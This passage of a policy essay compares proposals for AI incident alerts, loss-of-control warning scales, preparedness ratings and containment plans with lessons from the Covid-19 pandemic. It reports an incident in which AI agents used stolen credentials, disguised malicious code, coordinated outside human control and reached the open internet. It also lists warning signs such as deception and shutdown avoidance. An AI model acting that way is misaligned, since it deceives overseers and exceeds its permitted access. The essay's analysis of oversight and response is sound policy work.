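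Even a working channel would tell only two governments. Australia would have learned nothing from it about the breach of its health statistics site.

### Reports from the people who use AI

Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, has proposed something closer to a shared system. On 28 October, at an online meeting of leaders hosted by Finland and Norway, he suggested a voluntary pilot in which countries would exchange reports of AI failures and near misses. According to EconoTimes' *Wong Proposes Voluntary Pilot to Share Cross-Border AI Incident Reports* (2026), interested countries would first agree on categories of incident and what details to record, then look for secure ways to exchange reports, and decide after a trial whether a larger scheme is workable.

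Reports would come from governments, businesses and others who use AI, whereas most information now comes from developers. If a hospital can report an intruding agent to a foreign government, the agent's developer gains less by keeping quiet, because the incident is more likely to become known anyway. The pilot would also accept reports of events that no law requires anyone to report, so it could have covered the attack on Hugging Face. It would not have helped Services Australia, which had not noticed its intruder.

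Wong compared the idea with aviation. In the United States, pilots can report their own mistakes to NASA, which removes their names from the reports. If a pilot files within ten days and the violation was accidental, the aviation regulator normally waives the penalty, so it learns about dangers from people it could otherwise punish. Singapore promises in its proposal to respect commercial and security secrets, but a company would also want to know whether a report could lead to a fine or a ban abroad.

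Finland and Norway said experts from interested countries would continue the talks, but they set no timetable and did not say that anyone had accepted the pilot. The pilot as described is also better suited to learning from past failures than to warning of one in progress. The same secure connections could carry urgent warnings, but someone would have to be on duty to read them.

### How to grade the alarm

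The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, has designed a scale that could fill the gap between no alarm and a full one. Its paper *AI Loss of Control Risk* borrows a method that intelligence agencies use to watch for an attack. Analysts list the signs that would precede the event and track which of them have appeared. IST's seven signs include deception, efforts to avoid shutdown and unauthorised acquisition of resources, such as access permissions. Five warning levels follow, above a normal level of zero:

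1. The signs appear only in research or controlled tests.
2. Isolated incidents occur in ordinary use, or several research findings point to the same sign.
3. Several incidents in ordinary use show a consistent pattern.
4. Incidents are widespread, three or more signs appear in one case, there is evidence of strategic concealment, and measurable harm occurs.
5. Control mechanisms have failed, corrections don't work, and harm is large and hard to contain.

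The attack on Hugging Face is hard to rate on this scale. It came from an internal evaluation, which suggests level 1. But OpenAI's agents used stolen credentials, submitted malicious code under a harmless description and worked together outside human control. Those acts match three of the seven signs in a single case, which suggests level 4. The wording is also unclear about whether meeting one of the conditions for level 4 is enough. Two competent officials could therefore rate the incident three levels apart, even though it is the best documented of the year.

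One fix would be to grade an incident by the computers an agent reached, regardless of where its run began. A deeper problem is that the levels describe the state of the world, like a national terrorism threat level, and IST expects loss of control to emerge gradually. In a fast incident, the right level could go from 1 to 5 overnight. The framework by Gomez and colleagues, which grades single incidents, is better suited to fast ones.

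IST ran two exercises with elements of a loss-of-control incident and found a large gap in how people understood the consequences. A common scale could reduce that gap even if no treaty adopts it, because an official in Tokyo could say "level 3" to one in Ottawa and be understood. But nobody yet has the job of setting the level. IST also left the measures for reducing the risk to later publications.

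### Who could check a warning

Government AI safety institutes have the skills to check a warning. Ten members, including the United States, Britain, the EU, Japan and Singapore, launched an international network of these institutes in November 2024. China is not a member. The network has since dropped "safety" from its name and concentrates on methods for measuring and testing models, which it has tried out in joint exercises. Because the institutes already work together, they could quickly compare evidence from several countries, but the network has no duty to send alerts and no right to see a developer's logs.

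Wilkinson and colleagues recommend giving the institutes formal crisis-response mandates, with the conditions for using them set in advance. This looks like the cheapest improvement, because the institutes already exist. But an institute that depends on a developer's goodwill for access might still be slow to contradict that developer in public, as WHO was slow to criticise China.

The United Nations includes both powers, as well as many countries without a safety institute. In 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a yearly dialogue on how to govern it. The United States voted against appointing the panel's 40 members in February 2026. A panel that produces periodic assessments can help governments agree on what the risks are, but it can't verify an incident within hours. In a call published on 21 September, which Wong endorsed, the signatories asked governments to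 share reports of serious incidents and UN members to consider a new international institution.

| System | Graded alarm | Protection for those who report | Independent verification | Link from alarm to action | United States and China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amended health treaty | Two levels, neither of them early | Little against travel bans | WHO needs the state's consent to enter | Non-binding advice | China takes part; the United States rejected the changes |
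| US–China channel | None announced | None announced | None announced | None announced | Both |
| Singapore's pilot | None yet, only categories | Voluntary, with respect for secrets | Partly, through reports from users | None | No public commitment from either |
| IST's scale | Five levels | None | Would rely on documented evidence | Left to later work | Neither has adopted it |
| Network of AI institutes | None | None | Has the skills but no right to logs | None | United States only |
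| UN panel and dialogue | None | None | Scientific assessments, too slow for an emergency | None | China; the United States opposed the panel's appointment |

The AI designs could be combined, with the participants from the US–China channel, the levels from IST and the independent reports from Singapore's pilot. None of them yet obliges anyone to act on a warning. A small first obligation could be for each government that receives an alert to ask its own developers to search their logs for the same stolen credentials or addresses and report back within a day. This would take little effort if the alert were false, and it wouldn't punish the country that sent it. As a reward, the reporting country could get help with repairs and a promise that its partners would not block its models solely because of the report.

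By these tests, an early-warning system for AI assembled from today's proposals would be weaker than the disease system that failed in 2020. WHO had duty officers, a reporting deadline and a person authorised to raise the alarm. The one clear advantage for AI is that the two countries with the most capable models are talking directly to each other.

### Would a crisis bring agreement?

Wilkinson and colleagues doubt that better-designed summits will produce binding rules. The United States has no incentive to constrain its industry by treaty when it can regulate at home. China can't accept inspections that give outsiders access to confidential model parameters. The researchers argue that a crisis could weaken this resistance, and that governments should therefore prepare agreements now for quick adoption afterwards.

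Earlier crises give this idea mixed support. The table measures time from the start of each crisis, which we take to be WHO's global alert in March 2003 for SARS and the alarm in January 2020 for Covid-19.

| Crisis | Agreement | Time to adoption | Time to taking effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cuban missile crisis, 1962 | Hotline between Washington and Moscow | 8 months | 10 months |
| Chernobyl nuclear accident, 1986 | Convention on early notification of nuclear accidents | 5 months | 6 months |
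| SARS, 2003 | The 2005 health treaty | 2 years 2 months | 4 years 3 months |
| Covid-19, 2020 | Amendments to the health treaty | 4 years 4 months | 5 years 8 months |
| Covid-19, 2020 | Pandemic Agreement | 5 years 4 months | Not yet in effect |

The Pandemic Agreement took longer even though Covid-19 did far more damage than Chernobyl, so the content of the agreements explains the difference in speed better than the size of the crises. The hotline and the nuclear convention mainly required governments to talk to one another. The Pandemic Agreement also covered vaccines, manufacturing know-how and money, on which rich and poor countries had conflicting interests. An AI agreement on prompt warnings might therefore come quickly after a crisis, while one on sharing computing power or restricting development could take as long as the Pandemic Agreement.

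The nuclear negotiators also had earlier work to build on, because the International Atomic Energy Agency had published guidelines on reporting radioactive releases in January 1985, 15 months before the accident. This is good evidence for the recommendation to draft agreements early. The 2005 health treaty also supports it, because WHO's members had asked for a revision in 1995 and SARS prompted them to finish it.

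But a crisis can make agreement harder. Covid-19 left the United States and China blaming each other, and Trump cited WHO's handling of the pandemic as a reason for leaving the organisation. An AI attack that seemed to come from one of the two countries could end the dialogue meant to handle it. Wilkinson and colleagues recognise that crises don't reliably produce good governance, and treat the Covid-19 response as a cautionary tale. Their argument works best for a disaster that hurts both countries and that neither can easily blame on the other.

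The channel agreed in September 2026 is a small counterexample to their pessimism about the present. Washington and Beijing agreed to it without a catastrophe, about two months after the Hugging Face attack was disclosed. The incidents may have had little to do with the agreement, and an unstaffed channel is much weaker than a binding treaty. Still, the agreement suggests that near misses may be enough to produce a narrow deal about warnings, if governments fill in the details.

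A nuclear convention is an imperfect model for AI, because radiation can be detected from outside the country that released it. In 1986 a Swedish power plant detected fallout from Chernobyl before the Soviet government announced the accident. In 2017 instruments across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium, which scientists traced to the southern Urals. Russia denied responsibility despite the convention, but other countries still knew about the cloud. An AI agreement that only required governments to notify one another would lack that independent check. It would also need to let victims, cloud companies and outside assessors raise the alarm.

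## Which preparations helped in the pandemic, and do AI plans contain them?

An early-warning system helps only countries that can act on a warning. Shortly before the pandemic, in October 2019, Johns Hopkins University and the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a Washington non-profit, published the Global Health Security Index. It scored the readiness of 195 countries, using research by the Economist Intelligence Unit. CIDRAP's *Inaugural Global Health Security Index notes wide readiness gaps* reported that the United States came first with 83.5 points out of 100 and the United Kingdom second with 77.9. The United States also scored highest for early detection, and the United Kingdom scored highest for rapid response.

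By the end of 2020, Covid-19 had killed about one in every thousand people in both countries. It had killed about one in 57,000 in South Korea, which ranked ninth in the index, and 25 people in total in New Zealand, which ranked 35th.

The index rated countries as less prepared than its ranking alone suggests. The average score was 40.2, and Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Inaugural Global Health Security Index Finds No Country Is Prepared for Epidemics* (2019) led with the finding that no country was fully prepared. GHS Index's *The U.S. and COVID-19* repeated this in April 2020 to correct what it called misconceptions about the American score. The United States had also ranked only 19th for "risk environment", a category that includes political stability and public confidence in government. Still, the two top-ranked countries did no better than most, contrary to what a reader in 2019 would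 have expected.

### Do preparedness scores predict deaths?

*Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues, 2022), the best-known test of such scores, compared 177 countries and territories up to September 2021. It analysed infection rates separately from the share of infected people who died, because a country can be good at preventing infections and bad at treating them. It adjusted both rates for conditions that a government can't change during a pandemic, such as the age of its population, the seasons and national income, then checked whether the remaining differences correlated with 12 measures of preparedness, seven of healthcare capacity and ten social and political conditions.

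None of the preparedness measures had a meaningful link with either the infection rate or the death rate among those infected, but countries had fewer infections if more people trusted the government or agreed that most people can be trusted. If trust caused the difference, raising trust in government to at least Denmark's level in every country would have cut infections worldwide by 12.9% (95% uncertainty interval 5.7% to 17.8%), and doing the same for trust in other people would have cut them by 40.3% (24.3% to 51.4%). Trust had no clear link with the death rate.

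It is far from certain that trust was the cause. Distrustful societies also tend to be more unequal and more corrupt, and Bollyky and colleagues tested each factor separately, so they could not separate these effects. Some of the trust surveys were done as late as 2021, when people may already have been judging their government by its handling of the pandemic. About 61% of the variation in infection rates remained unexplained.

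Other researchers think the index looked bad because the death counts were bad. A country that tests few people reports few Covid deaths, and a young population has fewer deaths however well or badly its government prepares. Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*, corrected for both problems in 183 countries. They took each country's excess deaths and divided them by the number it would have had if people of each age had died of Covid at the American rate:

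ratio = excess deaths ÷ Σ (US death rate at age *i* × population at age *i*)

A country with 30,000 excess deaths and an expected 20,000 would have a ratio of 1.5. Better-prepared countries tended to have slightly more deaths before the age correction (a correlation of 0.11) and fewer after it (−0.39). After allowing for national income, a preparedness score five points higher was associated with a ratio 0.21 lower.

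This result depends on whose estimate of excess deaths one uses. It held with figures from one American institute but not with those from WHO or The Economist, which rely more on reported Covid deaths. Some of the researchers work for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which helps produce the index. But a separate study supports their point about undercounting. In *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness*, Ledesma, Papanicolas and colleagues (2024) found that better-prepared countries recorded infections and deaths more fully.

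The relationship between preparedness scores and deaths also depends on the date of the comparison. *The Global Health Security Index* (Goldschmidt, 2022) looked at Britain and the larger EU countries. Early in the pandemic, countries with higher scores on the index tended to have more deaths per person (a correlation of 0.52), but by July 2021 they tended to have fewer (−0.55). *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* (Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues, 2020) found that countries with high scores did not detect their first case any sooner in early 2020.

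The most recent study, Jang, Choi and colleagues' *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic* (2026), explains much of the disagreement. Across 59 countries, higher index scores went with fewer excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, but most of the link disappeared when advanced economies were compared only with one another, and emerging economies likewise. So the index can probably distinguish a rich, well-governed country from a poor one, but it isn't much help in comparing Britain with South Korea, which is the kind of comparison a British minister would want.

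Ledesma and colleagues found only a weak link, which could be due to chance, between deaths and the points the index gives for rehearsing response plans. This is awkward for anyone who plans exercises. Government effectiveness had one of the strongest links with deaths.

Public trust may matter less in an AI emergency than in a pandemic. A lockdown needs millions of people to cooperate, while a few engineers can stop a model that runs on a company's servers. But a government might still have to persuade people that their bank deposits are safe. After the outages of November 2026, some people began panic buying before they had heard an explanation.

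### Exercises in Britain and South Korea

In February 2016, British health officials rehearsed for a coronavirus in Exercise Alice, which simulated a MERS outbreak in England. They asked for a paper on how South Korea had handled its MERS outbreak, and for a comparison of quarantine and self-isolation for people who had been in contact with a patient. The government did not publish the report on the exercise until 2021, after a doctor had pressed for its release.

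That October about 950 people took part in Exercise Cygnus, which simulated the seventh week of a severe influenza pandemic. The organisers concluded that Britain's plans and resources were not sufficient for such a pandemic, and drew 22 detailed lessons. By June 2020 the government had fully carried out only eight of them. Preparations for leaving the EU without a deal had taken staff away from the work.

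Acting on all 22 lessons from Exercise Cygnus would not have stopped Covid-19. The exercise assumed the virus was already everywhere, so its lessons were mostly about coping, for example with overcrowded hospitals and the demand for social care. But the pandemic bill that officials drafted after the exercise did prove useful, as the basis for the Coronavirus Act.

South Korea was much luckier with the timing of its exercise. On 17 December 2019 its disease experts rehearsed what they would do if a family came back from China with an unknown pneumonia. They worked out how to test for a virus that nobody had identified, and within weeks they were doing it. The exercise also helped because the participants ran the laboratories and could use what they had learned the next morning. In Britain the lessons of Cygnus went to several departments, each with other priorities.

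### What was ready in 2020

The vaccines came quickly because most of the scientific work was already done. Researchers at the US National Institutes of Health had been developing a MERS vaccine with the company Moderna, and they knew how to hold a coronavirus's spike protein in the shape that the immune system needs to recognize. The vaccine used messenger RNA, a set of instructions for making that protein, so adapting it to a new virus required only new instructions. Moderna settled on them two days after Zhang Yongzhen's laboratory released the genome, and the first volunteer was injected 63 days later.

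Money then allowed manufacturers to carry out steps in parallel that they normally do one after another. In May 2020 the US government launched Operation Warp Speed, which ordered vaccines from six developers before it knew whether any of the vaccines worked. The six used three different technologies, so one scientific failure could not stop them all. By the end of 2021, American regulators had cleared only three. Warp Speed planned less well for getting people vaccinated. It aimed to vaccinate 20 million Americans by the end of 2020, but only about 3 million had received a dose by then.

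Britain's main success was the RECOVERY drug trial, which enrolled its first patient on 19 March 2020, nine days after its organisers drafted the protocol. They used a simple design that Oxford researchers had developed in the 1980s to test heart attack treatments. Doctors filled in a short form, a computer assigned the treatment at random, and the main outcome was whether the patient was alive 28 days later. The NHS gave the trial access to more than 175 hospitals. In June the trial showed that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, cut deaths by about a third among patients on ventilators. It also showed that hydroxychloroquine, which doctors around the world were already prescribing, did not help.

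In the same month, the same country was late to lock down and ahead of the world in testing treatments, a difference that a single national score can't show.

After MERS, South Korea put in place the legal permission, laboratories and companies for testing, and by mid-March it had tested more than 250,000 people. In the United States, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention sent out a faulty test in early February, and most other laboratories could not use their own tests until regulators relaxed the rules on 29 February. The index had given the United States credit for its good laboratories, but they were of little use without permission to test.

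In each of these successes, people had built or used the main parts before the emergency, the parts suited a whole class of diseases, and someone had the authority or money to start before the evidence was complete. But such features are easy to pick out afterwards, and some preparations that had them still failed. The US government began paying for a cheap portable ventilator in 2010, but a larger company bought the manufacturer and dropped the project, and the replacement was not ready when Covid-19 arrived.

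### What the AI plans prepare

Post-quantum cryptography is the clearest AI counterpart to the vaccine platforms. Its standards existed two years before AI companies found weaknesses in older methods. Plans for AI emergencies contain less that is already built.

RAND's 2025 recommendations, by Somani and colleagues, cover detection, escalation and containment. Gruetzemacher's *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) describes them as emphasising organisational readiness and coordination among many parties. A second 2025 RAND paper, by Boudreaux and colleagues, sets out the institutions that a response would need. Both RAND papers are sensible lists of what a government should have, but Britain had roughly that kind of list after Exercise Cygnus.

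RAND has also run exercises called "Day After AGI", in which participants play senior US security officials in an AI crisis. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, or AI that can match people at most intellectual work. In one scenario, cyberattacks disrupt an American city, and the players do not know whether a foreign government or an AI system is responsible. Many of their choices depended on the answer. It is useful to learn this before a real crisis, and it supports the case for a technical team that can compare victims' logs. But a research institute can't make a government apply the lessons, and Britain's government did not apply most of the lessons from an exercise it had run itself.

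### A registry of promises

Mengesha proposes a way to settle decisions before a crisis. A public authority would keep a library of scenarios, chosen by an independent panel with rotating members. AI developers, cloud companies, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies would each file an "if-then" plan for each scenario, stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The authority would compare the plans to find gaps and update the library based on drills and real incidents.

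Suppose a cloud company plans to cut off a runaway agent as soon as the government orders it to, but the government plans to issue an order only if the company asks for one. Each plan looks fine on its own, but together they mean that nobody would act. It is much better to discover this by comparing the plans beforehand than during an attack. Ministers in February 2020 had no agreed point at which to stop waiting, and a registry would at least show which organisations still lacked one.

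Mengesha expects companies to resist, because a written trigger limits their freedom and costs money to get right. To overcome this resistance, organisations with good plans could get lighter regulation, government contracts or access to public computing power. They could also post a bond and lose it if they failed to act when their own trigger was met. The bond is an attractive idea, but a company about to lose money has a reason to deny that the trigger was met, so the bond would work best with triggers that outsiders can check, such as an agent's entry into another organisation's computers.

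### Planning without a forecast

Britain kept influenza at the top of its risk register from 2008 to 2020 and then faced Covid-19, which people could spread without symptoms. In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) use this example to argue against preparing for whichever disaster seems most likely. They propose that governments list many different AI crises, work out what they would need to be able to do in each, and invest first in the abilities that are useful in most of them.

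The method has three steps:

1. **Choose the scenarios.** The team took four kinds of threat: loss of control, concentration of power, AI-assisted biological attacks and AI-assisted cyberattacks. For each, they picked three yes-or-no features, such as whether anyone intended the harm, and looked for a scenario for each of the eight combinations. This keeps one worry from dominating. Of 15 American planning scenarios from the 2000s, 12 were about terrorism.
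2. **Rate the capabilities.** A capability is an action and a target, such as "contain" and "deployment". Raters decide whether it is relevant to the scenario, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether anything could replace it. They then score how well it would work and how much damage it would do to others.
3. **Apply a rule.** A cautious government might want only measures that never backfire. Another might want insurance against the very worst cases. Both can use the same ratings.

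In the pilot, the team rated 13 of 65 capabilities, each at most twice. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries came near the top under most rules because they helped a little in almost every scenario. Under a strict rule that counted only decisive measures, mobilising institutions qualified in 4% of scenarios and containing a deployed model in 32%.

The team also estimated how much a government could improvise. In loss-of-control scenarios, 62% of capability-scenario pairs called for something a government would have to prepare beforehand, compared with 36% in cyberattack scenarios. Some loss-of-control scenarios needed 12 of the 13 capabilities, with no substitute for any of the 12. If each had an independent 90% chance of working, all 12 would work 28% of the time (0.9^12).

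Mengesha and colleagues rightly treat these results as tentative, because a small team made the judgements about events that have never happened. Rating all 65 capabilities against 28 scenarios would take thousands of judgements. The method also does not check which capabilities any government has, and it does not set triggers. Its best feature, which the vaccine platforms share, is a preference for tools that suit many emergencies. Two of the recommendations, naming a lead institution for each type of crisis and checking which companies and foreign regulators would take that institution's calls, would cost very little.

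### A response plan that starts after detection

Gruetzemacher offers the most detailed plan for stopping an AI system that has escaped control. The plan separates accidents, such as many AI agents interacting too fast for people to follow, from cases where an AI system works against the people trying to stop it. Against a hostile system, governments would escalate from closer monitoring to shutting down networks and, in the worst case, power supplies. For accidents, Gruetzemacher recommends circuit-breakers, which are automatic measures that people install beforehand and can reset quickly.

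Circuit-breakers have at least a good record of triggering on time. American stock exchanges adopted them after the crash of 1987, and in March 2020 they automatically halted trading on four days, for 15 minutes each time. But everyone can see from a public stock index when prices have fallen too far. There is no equivalent index for AI agents, and OpenAI took 11 days to notice that its own agents had reached the open internet.

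The plan's main omission is detection and verification. Gruetzemacher leaves them out, arguing that a response should still work when both work poorly. That may be true of measures that are always on, such as hardware that blocks commands without a human's cryptographic approval, but not of measures that someone or something has to trigger, because those depend on detection. The plan also sets aside the geopolitical consequences of containment, although it calls international coordination essential and accepts that stopping a system might mean violating another country's sovereignty. A government could use the plan to cut off a data centre, but would find no guidance on how to ask another government to do so.

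The plan is stronger on resilience. If hospitals and food suppliers can cope without networks for a few days, officials will be more willing to order a shutdown. These preparations also help after a storm or an ordinary cyberattack, so they are easier to justify to a finance ministry.

| What helped in 2020 | Nearest AI counterpart | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccine platforms | Post-quantum standards; the resilience measures of Gruetzemacher | Ready remedies for a misbehaving agent |
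| Purchases before approval | Resources declared in the registry of Mengesha | Public money committed before an incident |
| A ready trial design | None in these plans | An agreed way to compare remedies during an incident |
| Testing systems | RAND's recommendations on detection | Permission for outsiders to search developers' logs |

The gap in the third row would be fairly easy to fill. Engineers facing a misbehaving agent will probably try several remedies at once, as doctors did in March 2020, and will not learn which one worked. A developer could agree on a protocol beforehand for randomly assigning remedies to different runs, for example changing an instruction in some and blocking a tool in others. With agents that take more than a hundred actions an hour, the developer might have an answer the same day. If the agents were doing serious harm, the developer should stop them all instead.

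### Rating countries' readiness for AI

*Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) is something like a health security index for AI. The World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, published it in November. It rates 24 countries on 22 indicators and gives each a grade of S, A, B, C or D. The report describes the top two grades as "relatively stable arrangements".

| Indicator | Share of the 24 countries graded S or A |
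|---|---|
| Identifying and monitoring risks | About two-thirds |
| Responding to incidents, recovering and reviewing | Around 40% |
| Cross-border alerts and joint exercises | Under 30% |
| Reporting incidents and sharing near misses | Around a quarter |

The AI ratings could mislead in the same way as the health index, because both rely on public documents and so favour governments that publish a lot. Council on Foreign Relations' *What a Global Health Survey Found Months Before the Coronavirus Pandemic* explains that the health researchers used public data to answer 140 questions about each country. Richer countries also do better in the AI ratings, so these may partly measure wealth, as Jang and colleagues suspect the health scores did.

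Under the criteria for incident response, a country earns an A if it has an emergency plan that covers AI, one supporting arrangement such as coordination between agencies, and a record of at least one exercise or real response. By that standard, Britain would have earned an A for pandemics in 2019, because it had a national plan and a crisis committee and had held Exercise Cygnus. It would have kept that grade even though the government did not act on most of the exercise's lessons.

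The AI assessment avoids some of the health index's mistakes. It gives no overall score or ranking, and it warns readers not to treat the grades as a ranking. It also separates written rules from records of action. It counts general cybersecurity rules only if they mention AI, which may make countries look less ready than they are, because the same emergency team might well handle an attack by an AI agent. Australia's experience suggests that this choice is reasonable, though, since its procedures worked for malicious hacking but not for OpenAI's email.

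A better rating would measure performance. An assessor could send each government a realistic report of an AI incident at 2.42 on a Thursday morning, using its public contact address, and time how long the report takes to reach someone who can order a response. In September 2026, OpenAI's email took almost 36 hours to reach the security team at Services Australia. Governments would have to agree to the test without knowing the date, and some would refuse. The test would not show how a country would cope with a disaster, but it would have revealed that the inbox was unread, which assessors could not learn from a published plan.
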